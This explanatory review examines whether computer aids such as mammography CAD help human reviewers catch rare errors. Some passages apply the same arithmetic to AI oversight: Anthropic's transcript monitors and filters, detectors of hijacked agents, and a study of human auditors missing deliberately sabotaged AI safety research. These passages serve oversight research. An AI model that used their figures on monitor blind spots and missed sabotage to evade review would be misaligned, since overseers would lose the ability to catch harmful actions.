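# Does AI Assistance Help Human Reviewers Catch Rare Critical Errors?

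## What makes a rare critical error hard to catch, and how is success measured?

Screening means searching a large amount of mostly normal material for the few cases that need action. Radiologists screen mammograms, which are breast X-rays, from women without symptoms. Cytology screeners examine cervical cells under a microscope for signs of cancer or of the changes that lead to it. More recently, people at AI companies have begun screening transcripts for the few in which an AI model did something dangerous. Each transcript records the requests the model received in one session, what it wrote and what it did.

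A reviewer examines a case and decides whether it needs action. Radiologists call this person a "reader", and cytologists say "screener". Reviewers in all three fields now often have a computer to help them, mainly because there is so much to look at. Clinics in the United States perform nearly 40 million mammograms a year, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, and only about 5 in 1,000 screening examinations involve a cancer. The proportions are even more extreme for transcripts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collected figures that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had published about its own internal use of AI. Anthropic's monitors, which are AI models that read transcripts and flag suspicious ones, flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. People read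 about 50, according to Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. Nobody knows how many of the unread transcripts contain a serious failure.

### Four measures and a worked example

Prevalence is the share of cases that contain the problem the reviewer is looking for. Sensitivity is the share of problems that the reviewer catches. (Machine-learning papers call this "recall", but in screening a recall means calling a woman back for further tests.) Specificity is the share of normal cases that the reviewer correctly passes. Positive predictive value, or "precision" in machine learning, is the share of alarms that are correct.

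Take 100,000 screening examinations with 500 cancers among them, and reviewers who work at 85% sensitivity and 91% specificity. They find 425 cancers and miss 75. They also recall 9% of the 99,500 healthy women, which is 8,955 people. Of 9,380 alarms, then, 425 are real: about 4.5%. In general,

positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)).

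The figures in the example are typical. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports 85.3% sensitivity and 91.6% specificity for American mammograms that radiologists read with computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious places on an image for a reviewer to judge. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) reports 87.6% sensitivity and 90.2% specificity for 1.8 million digital mammograms from 2011 to 2018. In that group, 5.2% of recalls led to a cancer diagnosis.

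If equally accurate reviewers read 100,000 cases with only one true case among them, they would have an 85% chance of catching it and would raise about 9,000 false alarms, so fewer than 0.01% of alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real at the same sensitivity, they would have to raise less than one false alarm per 100,000 normal cases. That requires a specificity above 99.999%, which is far higher than any reviewer in breast screening achieves.

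Testing detection software on convenient samples gives misleading results because of the same arithmetic. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied software that reads the record of an AI agent's actions and flags agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.879. This is the chance that a randomly chosen problem case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet at a prevalence of 2%, the detector raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. In the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi et al. audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none varied that share. Specificity also depended on which normal cases the testers had included. Changing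 only the proportion of harmless sessions that resembled attacks moved the positive predictive value between 3.9% and 11.7%.

### Ability and threshold

Sensitivity depends both on how well a reviewer can tell problem cases from normal ones and on how readily they raise an alarm. Signal detection theory measures these separately. In its simplest form, the theory assumes that each case gives the reviewer some level of suspicion on a single scale. Suspicion is higher on average for problem cases than for normal ones, but the two distributions overlap. The distance between the averages, in units of the standard deviation that both distributions share, is d′ ("d-prime"). It measures the reviewer's ability to tell the cases apart. The criterion is the level of suspicion above which the reviewer raises an alarm. Reviewers can raise or lower it at will without changing d′.

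Sensitivity and specificity are enough to estimate d′: d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity), where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For the reviewers in the example, d′ is 1.04 + 1.34, or about 2.38. If d′ stays at that value, moving the threshold gives these results for the same 100,000 women.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Cancers found (of 500) | Healthy women recalled | Alarms that are real |
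|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 75% | 375 | about 4,400 | 7.8% |
| As in the example | 85% | 425 | 8,955 | 4.5% |
| Looser | 95% | 475 | about 23,100 | 2.0% |

Raising sensitivity from 85% to 95% without any gain in skill finds 50 more cancers but recalls about 14,000 more healthy women. A reviewer who recalled everyone would reach 100% sensitivity. A report that an aid "increased sensitivity" therefore means little without knowing how the number of false alarms changed.

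Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2019), in *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, deliberately changed the threshold for recall. Five experienced radiologists read the same 200 cases, 20 of them with cancer, three times at intervals of at least two months. They could recall any number of cases the first time, at most 30 the second time and at most 20 the third. Median sensitivity fell from 0.80 to 0.65 and then 0.55, while median specificity rose from 0.81 to 0.92 and then 0.95. Those medians give a d′ of about 1.7, 1.8 and 1.8, which suggests that only the threshold changed. The researchers interpreted the results as a loss of performance because the median AUROC dropped from 0.84 to 0.75. But the radiologists gave confidence ratings only to lesions in the cases they recalled, and having fewer rated cases tends by itself to reduce the area under the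 curve. With five readers and 20 cancers, it is hard to be sure which interpretation is right.

A machine's marks can also shift the threshold. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection* reports a test in which 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms with and without CAD. The set included 31 interval cancers, which are cancers found after a negative screen and before the next one was due. Radiologists caught the cancer in 32.2% of cancer readings without the marks and 42.1% with them, but their recall rate for normal cases also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%. As a result, d′ barely changed, from 0.49 to 0.51.

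People who look for problems in AI work face the same tradeoff between missed problems and false alarms, but they are less able to tell bad work from good. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave 25 people full records of AI safety experiments and let them use AI tools to investigate. A researcher had deliberately sabotaged about half of the experiments. Counting any record to which an auditor assigned at least a 54% probability of sabotage as flagged, the auditors caught 51% of the sabotage they reviewed and flagged 31% of the honest work. With a 30% threshold, they caught 82% of the sabotage and flagged 73% of the honest work. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues estimate that if only 1% of records were sabotaged, about 1.6% of those flagged at a 50% threshold would involve sabotage, compared with 1% of records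 picked at random.

In theory, a reviewer should raise an alarm when the evidence favours "problem" over "normal" by more than a threshold ratio. That threshold is the odds against a problem, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm and divided by the harm of a miss. If 5 in 1,000 cases are problems, the odds against are 199 to 1. If only one in 100,000 is, the odds rise to 99,999 to 1, so even a very harmful miss may not justify acting on moderate suspicion. In practice, the threshold is often chosen more crudely. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes how the people who run a monitor set its threshold by how many flags reviewers have time to read. Reviewers may also shift their own thresholds as problems become rare, without being told to.

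### Five positions for the machine

"Computer assistance" covers several arrangements, and they fail in different ways.

| Position | What happens | How a true case can still slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Marks during the reading | The reviewer sees the case and the machine's marks together | The reviewer dismisses a correct mark, or looks less hard where there is none |
| Marks after a first reading | The reviewer records a verdict, then sees the marks and may revise it | The reviewer dismisses a correct mark |
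| Independent reader | The machine gives its own verdict, and a rule or another person settles disagreements | Both miss the case, or the settlement goes the wrong way |
| Triage before people look | The machine's score decides which cases people examine and how closely | The score is too low, and nobody looks properly |
| Selection for rescreening | People pass cases as normal, and the machine picks some of those for another look | The machine does not pick the case, or the next reviewer passes it too |

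When the machine only selects cases for rescreening after a person has passed them, it cannot cancel an alarm that a person has already raised. It can catch more errors, but this adds work and false alarms. Triage can lose cases because reviewers see only what the machine flags. If a monitor flags 80% of the dangerous transcripts and reviewers recognise 85% of those, together they catch 68%. Anthropic's system is a triage system with an extra stage, in which one of its monitors passes its flags to a filter that discards 95% of them before a researcher sees any.

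These positions were in use or under discussion long before current AI. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, described CAD as a reliable second reader and suggested that it could be used for triage once its accuracy approached a radiologist's. They pointed to cytology, where a commercial system already identified some cervical slides that laboratories could file without human review.

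### When a second check adds something

The gain from a second check depends on its sensitivity among the cases that the first one missed, a number that reports of a machine's accuracy rarely include. In the example, the reviewers missed 75 of the 500 cancers. If a second check also has 85% sensitivity and its misses are independent of theirs, it catches about 64 of those 75, and 11 are still missed. If it misses exactly the same cases, it catches none of the 75, although its sensitivity over all 500 cancers is still 85%.

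Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. *Screening mammography* (von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues, 2018) examined double reading, in which two reviewers examine every case and a rule settles disagreements, among 54,808 women in the Capital Region of Denmark. Of 578 cancers, one reader missed 199 and the other 222. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 76 cancers, but the published counts imply that both missed at least 144. Double reading raised sensitivity to 72.0%, from 65.6% and 61.6% for the single readers, whereas unrelated misses would have allowed about 87%. The count includes cancers diagnosed up to two years after the screen, and some of those were probably not visible on the image, which would explain part of the overlap. Each reader had also flagged nine cancers that the joint decision cleared after discussion.

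The sabotage auditors also missed many of the same cases. Three to six people reviewed each record, yet 16 of the 33 acts of sabotage went undetected. A machine that misses different cases than people do would be more useful as a second check than another equally skilled person. The order of review also matters, because a reviewer who has already seen the machine's marks no longer gives an independent verdict.

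### Why the machine's own accuracy is not enough

According to Muralidhar and colleagues, research groups mostly tested CAD systems without a radiologist until the late 1990s. Lehman and colleagues note that the high sensitivities in such laboratory tests did not lead to more cancers being detected in clinics.

Success should be measured by comparing reviewers who use the software with the same reviewers working alone, because a correct mark helps only if the reviewer acts on it. Suppose the software marks 60 of the 75 cancers that reviewers would have missed, and the reviewers act on a third of those marks. They catch 20 more cancers, and sensitivity rises from 85% to 89%. In the test with 19 radiologists, the software marked the right place in 16 of the 31 cancers, or 52%, but the radiologists who saw its marks caught only 42%, so they must have passed over some marked cancers. They may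 have done so because the software also marked 73 of the 89 normal cases.

### Counting the cases nobody caught

Sensitivity is the share of actual cases that reviewers catch, so calculating it requires a count of the cases they missed, which look normal until something reveals them. In breast screening, the registries behind the figures from Onega and colleagues link mammography records to cancer registries and count a cancer diagnosed within 12 months of a negative screen as a miss. Another large American collection, the National Mammography Database, has no such link. It can report how many women are recalled, how many cancers are detected and what share of recalls is cancer, but not sensitivity or specificity. *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening* found the recall rate in all eleven breast screening guidelines it covered and the detection rate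 in ten, but only seven included the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one.

Even with registries, measured sensitivity depends on how long researchers wait for missed cancers to appear. The Danish researchers followed women for up to 24 months and so counted more cancers as missed, which explains part of the gap between their 72% and the American 87.6%. Danish readers also recall far fewer women. A single reviewer may detect too few cancers for their sensitivity to be reported. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Measures*, updated in 2026, cover 3.7 million examinations over eleven years. Of 165 radiologists who had read at least 1,000 examinations with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, 25 had not detected the ten cancers that the consortium requires before it includes a radiologist's sensitivity.

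A randomised trial partly solves the problem. Two large, randomly assigned groups contain about the same number of cancers, so if reviewers find more in one group, they have missed fewer there. The extra cancers may still be slow-growing ones that would never have done harm, so a fall in interval cancers is stronger evidence.

No registry links a dangerous action back to the transcript in which a monitor missed it. The action may never be noticed, or it may surface months later with nothing to connect it to that session. Anthropic's staff have looked for misses by reading some transcripts at random and by planting five known bad ones in a day's traffic. The filter forwarded four of the five to researchers. The share of flags that prove real is much easier to measure, but it can be high even when the monitor misses most of the dangerous transcripts.

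## Did computer-aided detection find more breast cancers?

In breast screening, researchers could use cancer registries to check whether radiologists caught more cancers once they had computer-aided detection (CAD). Transcript review has no such registries. Early studies suggested that CAD increased the number of cancers found by up to 20%, but in routine American practice the gain was close to zero.

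### What the software did

CAD systems searched each mammogram for two kinds of feature and gave each kind its own mark: microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer, and masses or distortions in the tissue. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012) cites a sensitivity of 98–99% for cancers that appear as microcalcifications, but only 15–20% of the cancers that screening detects appear that way. For other cancers, the software's sensitivity was usually 75–89% but sometimes as low as 50%. The software also put about two false marks on the average examination, or about 400 for every true one.

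The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required radiologists to interpret the images before looking at the CAD marks and did not let them disregard a suspicious area because the software had left it unmarked, according to the review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*. Used this way, CAD can only add to the areas a radiologist considers suspicious.

The FDA approved CAD for mammography in 1998. Its use grew slowly until 2002, when Medicare, the federal insurance programme that covers most older Americans, began paying more for it. Lehman and colleagues report that radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001, but for 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008. By 2015 Medicare was paying about $7 per examination for CAD and many private insurers were paying more than $20, for a total of over $400 million a year.

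### The early studies

Researchers first tested CAD software on old mammograms. One team gathered 1,083 cancers found by screening at 13 facilities and reviewed 427 earlier mammograms from the same women. Two thirds of these earlier mammograms showed the cancer in hindsight. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* reports the main result, published in 2000, that radiologists had a false-negative rate of 21%, which CAD could have reduced by 77%. Achieving that reduction in practice would have required radiologists to act on every correct mark. A 2004 press release from the Radiological Society of North America was titled *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate*, but the research behind it was also retrospective and showed only that specialists "had the potential to identify 71 percent of missed cancers".

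Other researchers gave radiologists test sets with far more cancers than they would see in a clinic. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports one such test with 19 radiologists. Seventeen caught more cancers with the computer's marks, but all 19 also recalled more women.

In sequential studies, which took place in working clinics, the radiologist recorded a verdict on each woman, looked at the computer's marks, and then recorded a second verdict. The best-known example, published by Freer and Ulissey in 2001, covered 12,860 women at a breast centre in Plano, Texas. Radiologists found 41 cancers on their own and eight more after seeing the marks, a gain of 19.5%. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, which is about 150 more women, or 19 for each extra cancer. The share of biopsies that revealed cancer stayed at 38%, and the share of cancers at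 an early stage rose from 73% to 78%. CancerNetwork reported that Freer told a conference no other new technology had increased detection so much at one time.

The software marked 40 of the 49 cancers, and the radiologists found 41 without it. It must therefore have left nine of those 41 unmarked, so ruling out cancer wherever it made no mark would have been dangerous. The radiologists dismissed 97.4% of its marks.

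Eight cancers is a small number, so allowing for chance, the true gain could be anywhere from about 8% to 38%. Later sequential studies were larger. In *Screening mammograms*, by Morton, Whaley and colleagues, radiologists read 21,349 mammograms first without CAD and then with it. Robert Nishikawa, a CAD researcher at the University of Chicago, combined seven large sequential studies and found that CAD raised the number of cancers detected by 9.3% and the recall rate by 12.4%, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie (2011).

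### CAD in ordinary clinics

Most women in these studies had their mammograms read by radiologists who knew that researchers would compare their two verdicts. To see what happened in everyday work, other researchers compared large numbers of examinations with and without CAD.

In 2004, Gur and colleagues published results for 24 radiologists at an academic practice that had introduced CAD. The radiologists found 3.49 cancers per 1,000 examinations without CAD and 3.55 with it, a gain of 1.7%. They recalled 11.4% of women either way. The true change in detection could plausibly have been anywhere from an 11% loss to a 19% gain, so this study alone could not rule out a useful benefit.

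A much more critical study followed in April 2007. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues examined 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during that time. The US National Institutes of Health, which partly funded the work, announced it under the title *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). These are the results at the seven facilities:

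| Measure | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 examinations | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The biopsy rate rose by 19.7%. This increase, the extra recalls and the fall in specificity were statistically significant, but the gains in sensitivity and detection were not. Fenton's team estimated that for every additional cancer found with CAD, radiologists would falsely recall 156 women and 14 women would have an unnecessary biopsy. This estimate assumes that CAD did find additional cancers. In Plano, the corresponding total was 19 recalls for each extra cancer.

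The team also reported a lower AUROC with CAD, 0.871 against 0.919, and concluded that CAD had reduced accuracy. But that comparison included the 36 facilities that never used CAD. At the seven that adopted it, d′ by the simple calculation was 2.15 before and 2.13 after. Radiologists there seem to have lowered their threshold for recall, with little change in their ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue.

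Only 156 of the study's 2,351 women with cancer had mammograms from the facilities' CAD periods, so the estimated sensitivity with CAD, 84.0%, has a 95% confidence interval from 77.3% to 89.4%. The researchers calculated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms, half with CAD and half without, to detect a change in sensitivity reliably. Their evidence that CAD led to extra recalls was therefore much stronger than their evidence that it found no more cancers.

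### Objections to the 2007 study

Many breast radiologists defended CAD. Ridley (2007), in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*, collected their objections and the researchers' replies.

Some thought that the radiologists had not had enough time to learn to use the marks. Ferris Hall, who wrote the accompanying editorial, also raised this possibility, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. Fenton replied that the facilities had used CAD for an average of 18 months, that leaving out the first three months made no real difference, and that the effects did not fade over time. This makes it unlikely that the radiologists just needed a brief period to adjust, but it does not show what would happen after much more practice, since they had used CAD on only 821 examinations on average.

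Stamatia Destounis, a radiologist who had published favourable research on CAD, pointed out that the radiologists at the seven CAD facilities had less experience than those at the other 36, and that their patients had a lower risk of cancer. These differences do not explain why specificity fell at the seven facilities after they adopted CAD, because their patients and radiologists were similar before and after.

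The sharpest disagreement was over ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk duct. After the facilities adopted CAD, detection of DCIS rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 examinations, while detection of invasive cancer fell from 2.98 to 2.63. Stephen Feig, a professor of radiology, saw this as a shift towards earlier detection, because he expected most DCIS to become invasive. Fenton answered that many such tumours may grow too slowly to cause harm, and that regular screening might catch others at an early invasive stage without CAD. The American College of Radiology, in its official statement (ACR, 2007), called the increase in DCIS detection statistically significant. That was true of DCIS as a share of all cancers, which rose from 28.1% to 37.4%, but the increase per 1,000 examinations could have been due to chance.

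Andy Smith of Hologic, the company that owned the CAD manufacturer, asked why the researchers had dismissed a trend towards fewer interval cancers. The published figures imply a fall from about 1.0 to 0.8 per 1,000 examinations, but the lower rate is based on only about 25 women with interval cancers, too few to distinguish a benefit from chance.

The College also suggested that newer software might perform better. Carl D'Orsi, one of the study's researchers, said that radiologists had to finish their reading before turning to CAD and should not drop a concern because the software had not marked it. Carol Lee, who chaired the College's breast imaging commission, told Diagnostic Imaging that nobody knew how widespread misuse was. If misuse was common, CAD might have worked better if radiologists had used it correctly, but women at ordinary clinics would still have received the results that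 Fenton measured.

### CAD instead of a second reader

European screening programmes usually use double reading, so the practical question there was whether CAD could replace one of the two readers. This is different from asking whether CAD helps a single reader.

*Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (Yee, 2008) describes a comparison of 231,221 mammograms by Matthew Gromet, head of breast imaging at Charlotte Radiology in North Carolina. His practice switched from double reading to single reading with CAD in 2003. The same nine radiologists were first readers before the switch and single readers with CAD after it. They had read an average of 13,201 examinations with CAD, far more than Fenton's radiologists.

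| Method | Women recalled | Sensitivity | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 10.2% | 81.4% | 4.12 |
| Double reading | 11.9% | 88.0% | 4.46 |
| One reader with CAD | 10.6% | 90.4% | 4.20 |

Gromet concluded that CAD increased sensitivity with few extra recalls. Sensitivity was nine percentage points higher than for the first reader alone, but the number of cancers found rose by only 2%. The figures imply about 5.1 known cancers per 1,000 women in the first period and 4.6 in the second. One likely reason for the drop is that the second reader in the first period found some cancers the first reader had missed, which lowered the first reader's measured sensitivity. The CAD period had no second reader to find such misses. Part of the apparent gain in sensitivity therefore probably comes from this difference in how misses were discovered.

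*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) provides better evidence. This randomised trial in England assigned 31,057 women at three centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in the ratio 1:1:28. Most of the women had both, so the two methods could be compared on the same mammograms. Double reading found 199 of 227 cancers, and single reading with CAD found 198. The recall rate was 3.4% with double reading and 3.9% with CAD, a small but statistically significant difference of about 140 women.

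Both methods found 170 cancers, double reading found another 29 that the reader with CAD missed, and the reader with CAD found 28 that double reading missed. This total of 227 includes no cancer that both methods missed, so the reported sensitivities of about 87% overstate the share of all cancers caught, although the comparison between the methods still holds. Azavedo and colleagues make a similar point about the trial's incomplete follow-up. They also note that all the trial's readers had at least six years' experience and read more than 5,000 examinations a year.

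The trial had no group in which one person read without CAD, so it could not directly measure what CAD added to a single reader. But if double reading improves on single reading, the fact that one reader with CAD matched double reading suggests that CAD helped. This is the strongest evidence in CAD's favour, and it comes from experienced readers in a trial.

Azavedo and colleagues found only three other studies that met their criteria for comparing CAD with double reading, including Gromet's, and rated all three low quality. In one, radiologists detected 2.0 cancers per 1,000 with CAD and 2.4 with double reading. In another, readers using CAD recalled 6.1% of women, compared with 5.0% for double reading. Azavedo's team concluded that there was not enough evidence to say whether CAD could match a second reader.

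Paul Taylor and Henry Potts had already combined studies of CAD and studies of double reading in *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography* (2008). Ten studies compared single reading with and without CAD. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of detecting a cancer ran from 4% lower to 13% higher with CAD, while the odds of recall were 9% to 12% higher. With double reading and arbitration, in which someone settles the readers' disagreements, the odds of detection were 2% to 15% higher and the odds of recall 4% to 8% lower. The detection ranges overlap heavily, so the clearer advantage of double reading was its lower recall rate. In a 2008 conference summary, *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection*, Taylor and Potts saw strong grounds for preferring double reading.

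The effect on recalls varied widely between the studies, so the estimate for CAD is less certain than its narrow range suggests. *Meta-Analysis of Computer-aided Detection in Screening Mammography and Independent Double Reading* (Chang, Nishikawa and Pesce, 2008) was more favourable to CAD, finding that it improved detection about as much as independent double reading did, with a smaller increase in recalls. Independent double reading can be done without arbitration, which probably explains part of the disagreement about recalls.

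### Larger studies and digital images

Fenton's team later extended its work to 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, 25 of which used CAD. According to NEJM Clinician, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% after those centres adopted it, and the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Sensitivity did not change. The increase in recalls was much smaller than in the first study.

Lehman and colleagues then examined 625,625 digital screening mammograms taken from 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009, when CAD was already common. The 271 radiologists, from 66 facilities, read 495,818 of the mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without.

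| Measure | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Sensitivity | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled | 9.1% | 8.7% |

Only the difference in DCIS was statistically significant. Specificity did not fall, so the evidence that CAD increases recalls comes mainly from the earlier studies. The researchers also found no differences in performance after excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD, which answers the learning-curve objection much more strongly than Fenton could.

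One result suggested that CAD might do harm: among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without it, sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill between those who use CAD and those who don't. But these radiologists often worked at different sites with and without CAD, and they used it for a median of 93% of their examinations, so the unaided figure comes from a much smaller share of their work. Lehman and colleagues advised caution because this was a subgroup analysis.

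### Why the studies disagree

In a sequential study, all the cancers that a radiologist adds after seeing the marks are credited to CAD. If radiologists follow the rule against withdrawing findings, the second verdict can never catch fewer cancers than the first. Nishikawa warned that radiologists who know they will get a second look may read the mammogram only cursorily the first time. CAD then gets credit for cancers they would normally have found alone. Radiologists who know that colleagues will see the results may instead read more carefully than usual, leaving fewer cancers for CAD to add. In the English trial, according to AuntMinnie, readers received no CAD output for a small fraction of cases, which gave them a reason to read properly the first time.

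The results of a before-and-after study reflect any change in how carefully radiologists read and how readily they recall women, which is an advantage for someone deciding whether to buy the software. But other things may change over the same period, and Nishikawa argued that this design can also hide a real benefit.

Suppose 100 new cancers become detectable each year, and radiologists miss 20 of them but always find those 20 the next year. They find 100 cancers a year, 80 new ones and 20 missed the year before. If CAD then halves the number missed to ten, radiologists find 110 cancers in the first year, 90 new ones and the 20 missed the year before. From the second year on, only ten are left from the year before, so the total returns to 100. Radiologists still find ten of each year's new cancers one year sooner than they would without CAD, but the annual detection rate is the same as it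 was before CAD. Nishikawa therefore wanted researchers to look at the size and stage of the cancers, and to exclude before-and-after studies from meta-analyses such as Taylor and Potts's.

*Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (Levman, 2013) applied similar reasoning to sensitivity. A hypothetical centre finds 800 cancers a year, and another 200 come to light after a negative mammogram, so its measured sensitivity is 80%. CAD then reveals 100 more cancers that would otherwise have stayed hidden until a later screen. Measured sensitivity rises only to 81.8% (900 out of 1,100). But those 100 cancers were also present before CAD, when nobody counted them as missed. If they are included, the original sensitivity was 72.7% (800 out of 1,100) and the true gain is nine percentage points.

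These arguments show why the benefit of CAD could be more than small even when the measured gain is small, but they don't explain the extra recalls that Fenton found. Levman suggested that his argument might explain a fall in sensitivity, but it can't, because measured sensitivity still rises with CAD in his own example. Nishikawa's example assumes that every missed cancer goes undetected until the next screen. In reality, some cause symptoms before then, and finding those early enough would permanently raise the detection rate and reduce the number of interval cancers.

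Lehman and colleagues' data come from a period when many radiologists had long used CAD, so a temporary rise in detection could already have ended. Their comparison was also observational, and the groups examined with and without CAD differed. For example, 34% of the examinations without CAD were of Asian or Pacific Islander women, compared with 7% of those with it. The researchers adjusted for race, age and several other characteristics, but they could not rule out that radiologists used CAD more often for difficult cases.

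A benefit that doesn't show up in detection rates could still appear as fewer interval cancers. After adjustment, the odds of an interval cancer were 14% higher with CAD (95% confidence interval, 13% lower to 50% higher). A modest reduction remains possible, but a large one is unlikely unless the CAD group had harder cases in ways the researchers could not measure. The additional DCIS did not come with a clear drop in invasive cancer either. Each group had about 3.7 invasive cancers per 1,000 examinations, counting both detected and missed cases.

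## Why did the computer's marks add recalls but few cancers?

CAD software often marked cancers that radiologists had missed. Yet radiologists who used it in ordinary clinics found few or no extra cancers, and in several studies they recalled more healthy women. Researchers have blamed the number of false marks, the kinds of cancer the software was good at finding, the form of the marks and how radiologists used them. Some also point to how American insurers paid for CAD.

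### Thousands of false marks for each extra cancer

In the most favourable studies, CAD increased the number of cancers found by about 20%. Lehman and colleagues calculated that, for every 1,000 women screened, radiologists would find about one more cancer than the four or five they find without CAD. The software would also make between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks on those women's mammograms.

If the radiologist acts on 1% of those false marks, each on a different woman, 20 to 40 healthy women have further tests for each extra cancer found. To cut that number to between two and four, the radiologist has to dismiss 99.9% of the false marks and still recognise the correct one.

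Radiologists often fail to recognise a correct mark. Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, asked eight radiologists to read 300 mammograms with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). In 66 of the cases, a radiologist in the clinic had missed a cancer. On average, the eight radiologists in the study ignored 71% of the correct marks. With CAD, their sensitivity rose by 9.9% and their callback rate by 12.1%.

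Suppose the software marks one otherwise missed cancer per 1,000 women, but radiologists act on only 29% of such marks. Each extra cancer found then comes with more than three times as many false alarms as it would if they acted on all of those marks.

| False marks wrongly acted on | Needless work-ups per extra cancer, if radiologists act on every true mark | If they act on 29% of true marks |
|---|---|---|
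| 1% | 20–40 | 69–138 |
| 0.5% | 10–20 | 34–69 |
| 0.1% | 2–4 | 7–14 |

Fenton's team estimated 156 false recalls per extra cancer found, not far above the top of this range. The 1% is only an illustration, so the match is partly luck. But radiologists can evidently dismiss 99 of every 100 false marks and still recall many healthy women.

Dismissing so many false marks probably also teaches radiologists to expect that the next one is false. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) deliberately trained eight British readers to get used to dismissing marks when cancer was uncommon, by reducing the share of cancers from 25% in the first practice sets to 5% in the last. Cancer is even rarer in real screening. Each of these readers examined more than 5,000 mammograms a year. On Lehman's optimistic figures,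 a reader with that workload would see about five marks a year that revealed an overlooked cancer, among 10,000 to 20,000 false ones.

The evidence that this experience leads radiologists to reject true marks is indirect. Nishikawa's radiologists rejected most true marks even though more than a fifth of the mammograms in the test contained a cancer, perhaps out of habit from the clinic. But one radiologist had already missed these cancers, and they may have looked harmless. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, a report on an earlier presentation of the same study, says the radiologists mistook the cancers for benign findings. They were also twice as likely to reject a correct mark if the cancer was visible in two X-ray views and the software had marked it in only one.

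Gilbert and colleagues note that radiologists miss some cancers because they never look at the right place, and others because they look and see nothing to worry about. A mark can help with the first kind of miss but does much less for the second. In *Impact of computer-aided detection systems on radiologist accuracy with digital mammography* (2014), Cole, Zhang and colleagues found that the radiologists they tested rarely changed their decisions after seeing the marks.

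Radiologists usually recognise false marks quickly and dismiss them without harm to the patient, as Muralidhar and colleagues argued in defence of CAD. But when there are thousands of false marks, even the tiny share that radiologists don't dismiss leads to many recalls. Radiologists also dismiss true marks along with the false ones.

Radiologists can also overestimate the chance of cancer when CAD flags a mammogram. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) gave 28 radiologists the prevalence of cancer, the accuracy of an imaginary CAD system and its result for a mammogram they could not see. The radiologists' estimates of the chance of cancer were too high by 30 percentage points on average, and changing the prevalence made no significant difference to them, though it should have made a large one. If a system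 flags 95% of cancers and 5% of normal cases, a positive result means an 8.7% chance of cancer at a prevalence of 5 in 1,000, but a 50% chance at 50 in 1,000.

Only three of the 28 specialised in mammography. A radiologist in a clinic can look at the image, which is presumably why most marks there don't lead to a recall. The experiment may still help to explain why some false marks do.

### Help with cancers that radiologists already found

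CAD was best at detecting microcalcifications, but it could add little there because radiologists seldom missed them. In Lehman's data, radiologists without CAD caught 94.3% of ductal carcinoma in situ, which usually shows up as microcalcifications, but only 85.0% of invasive cancers.

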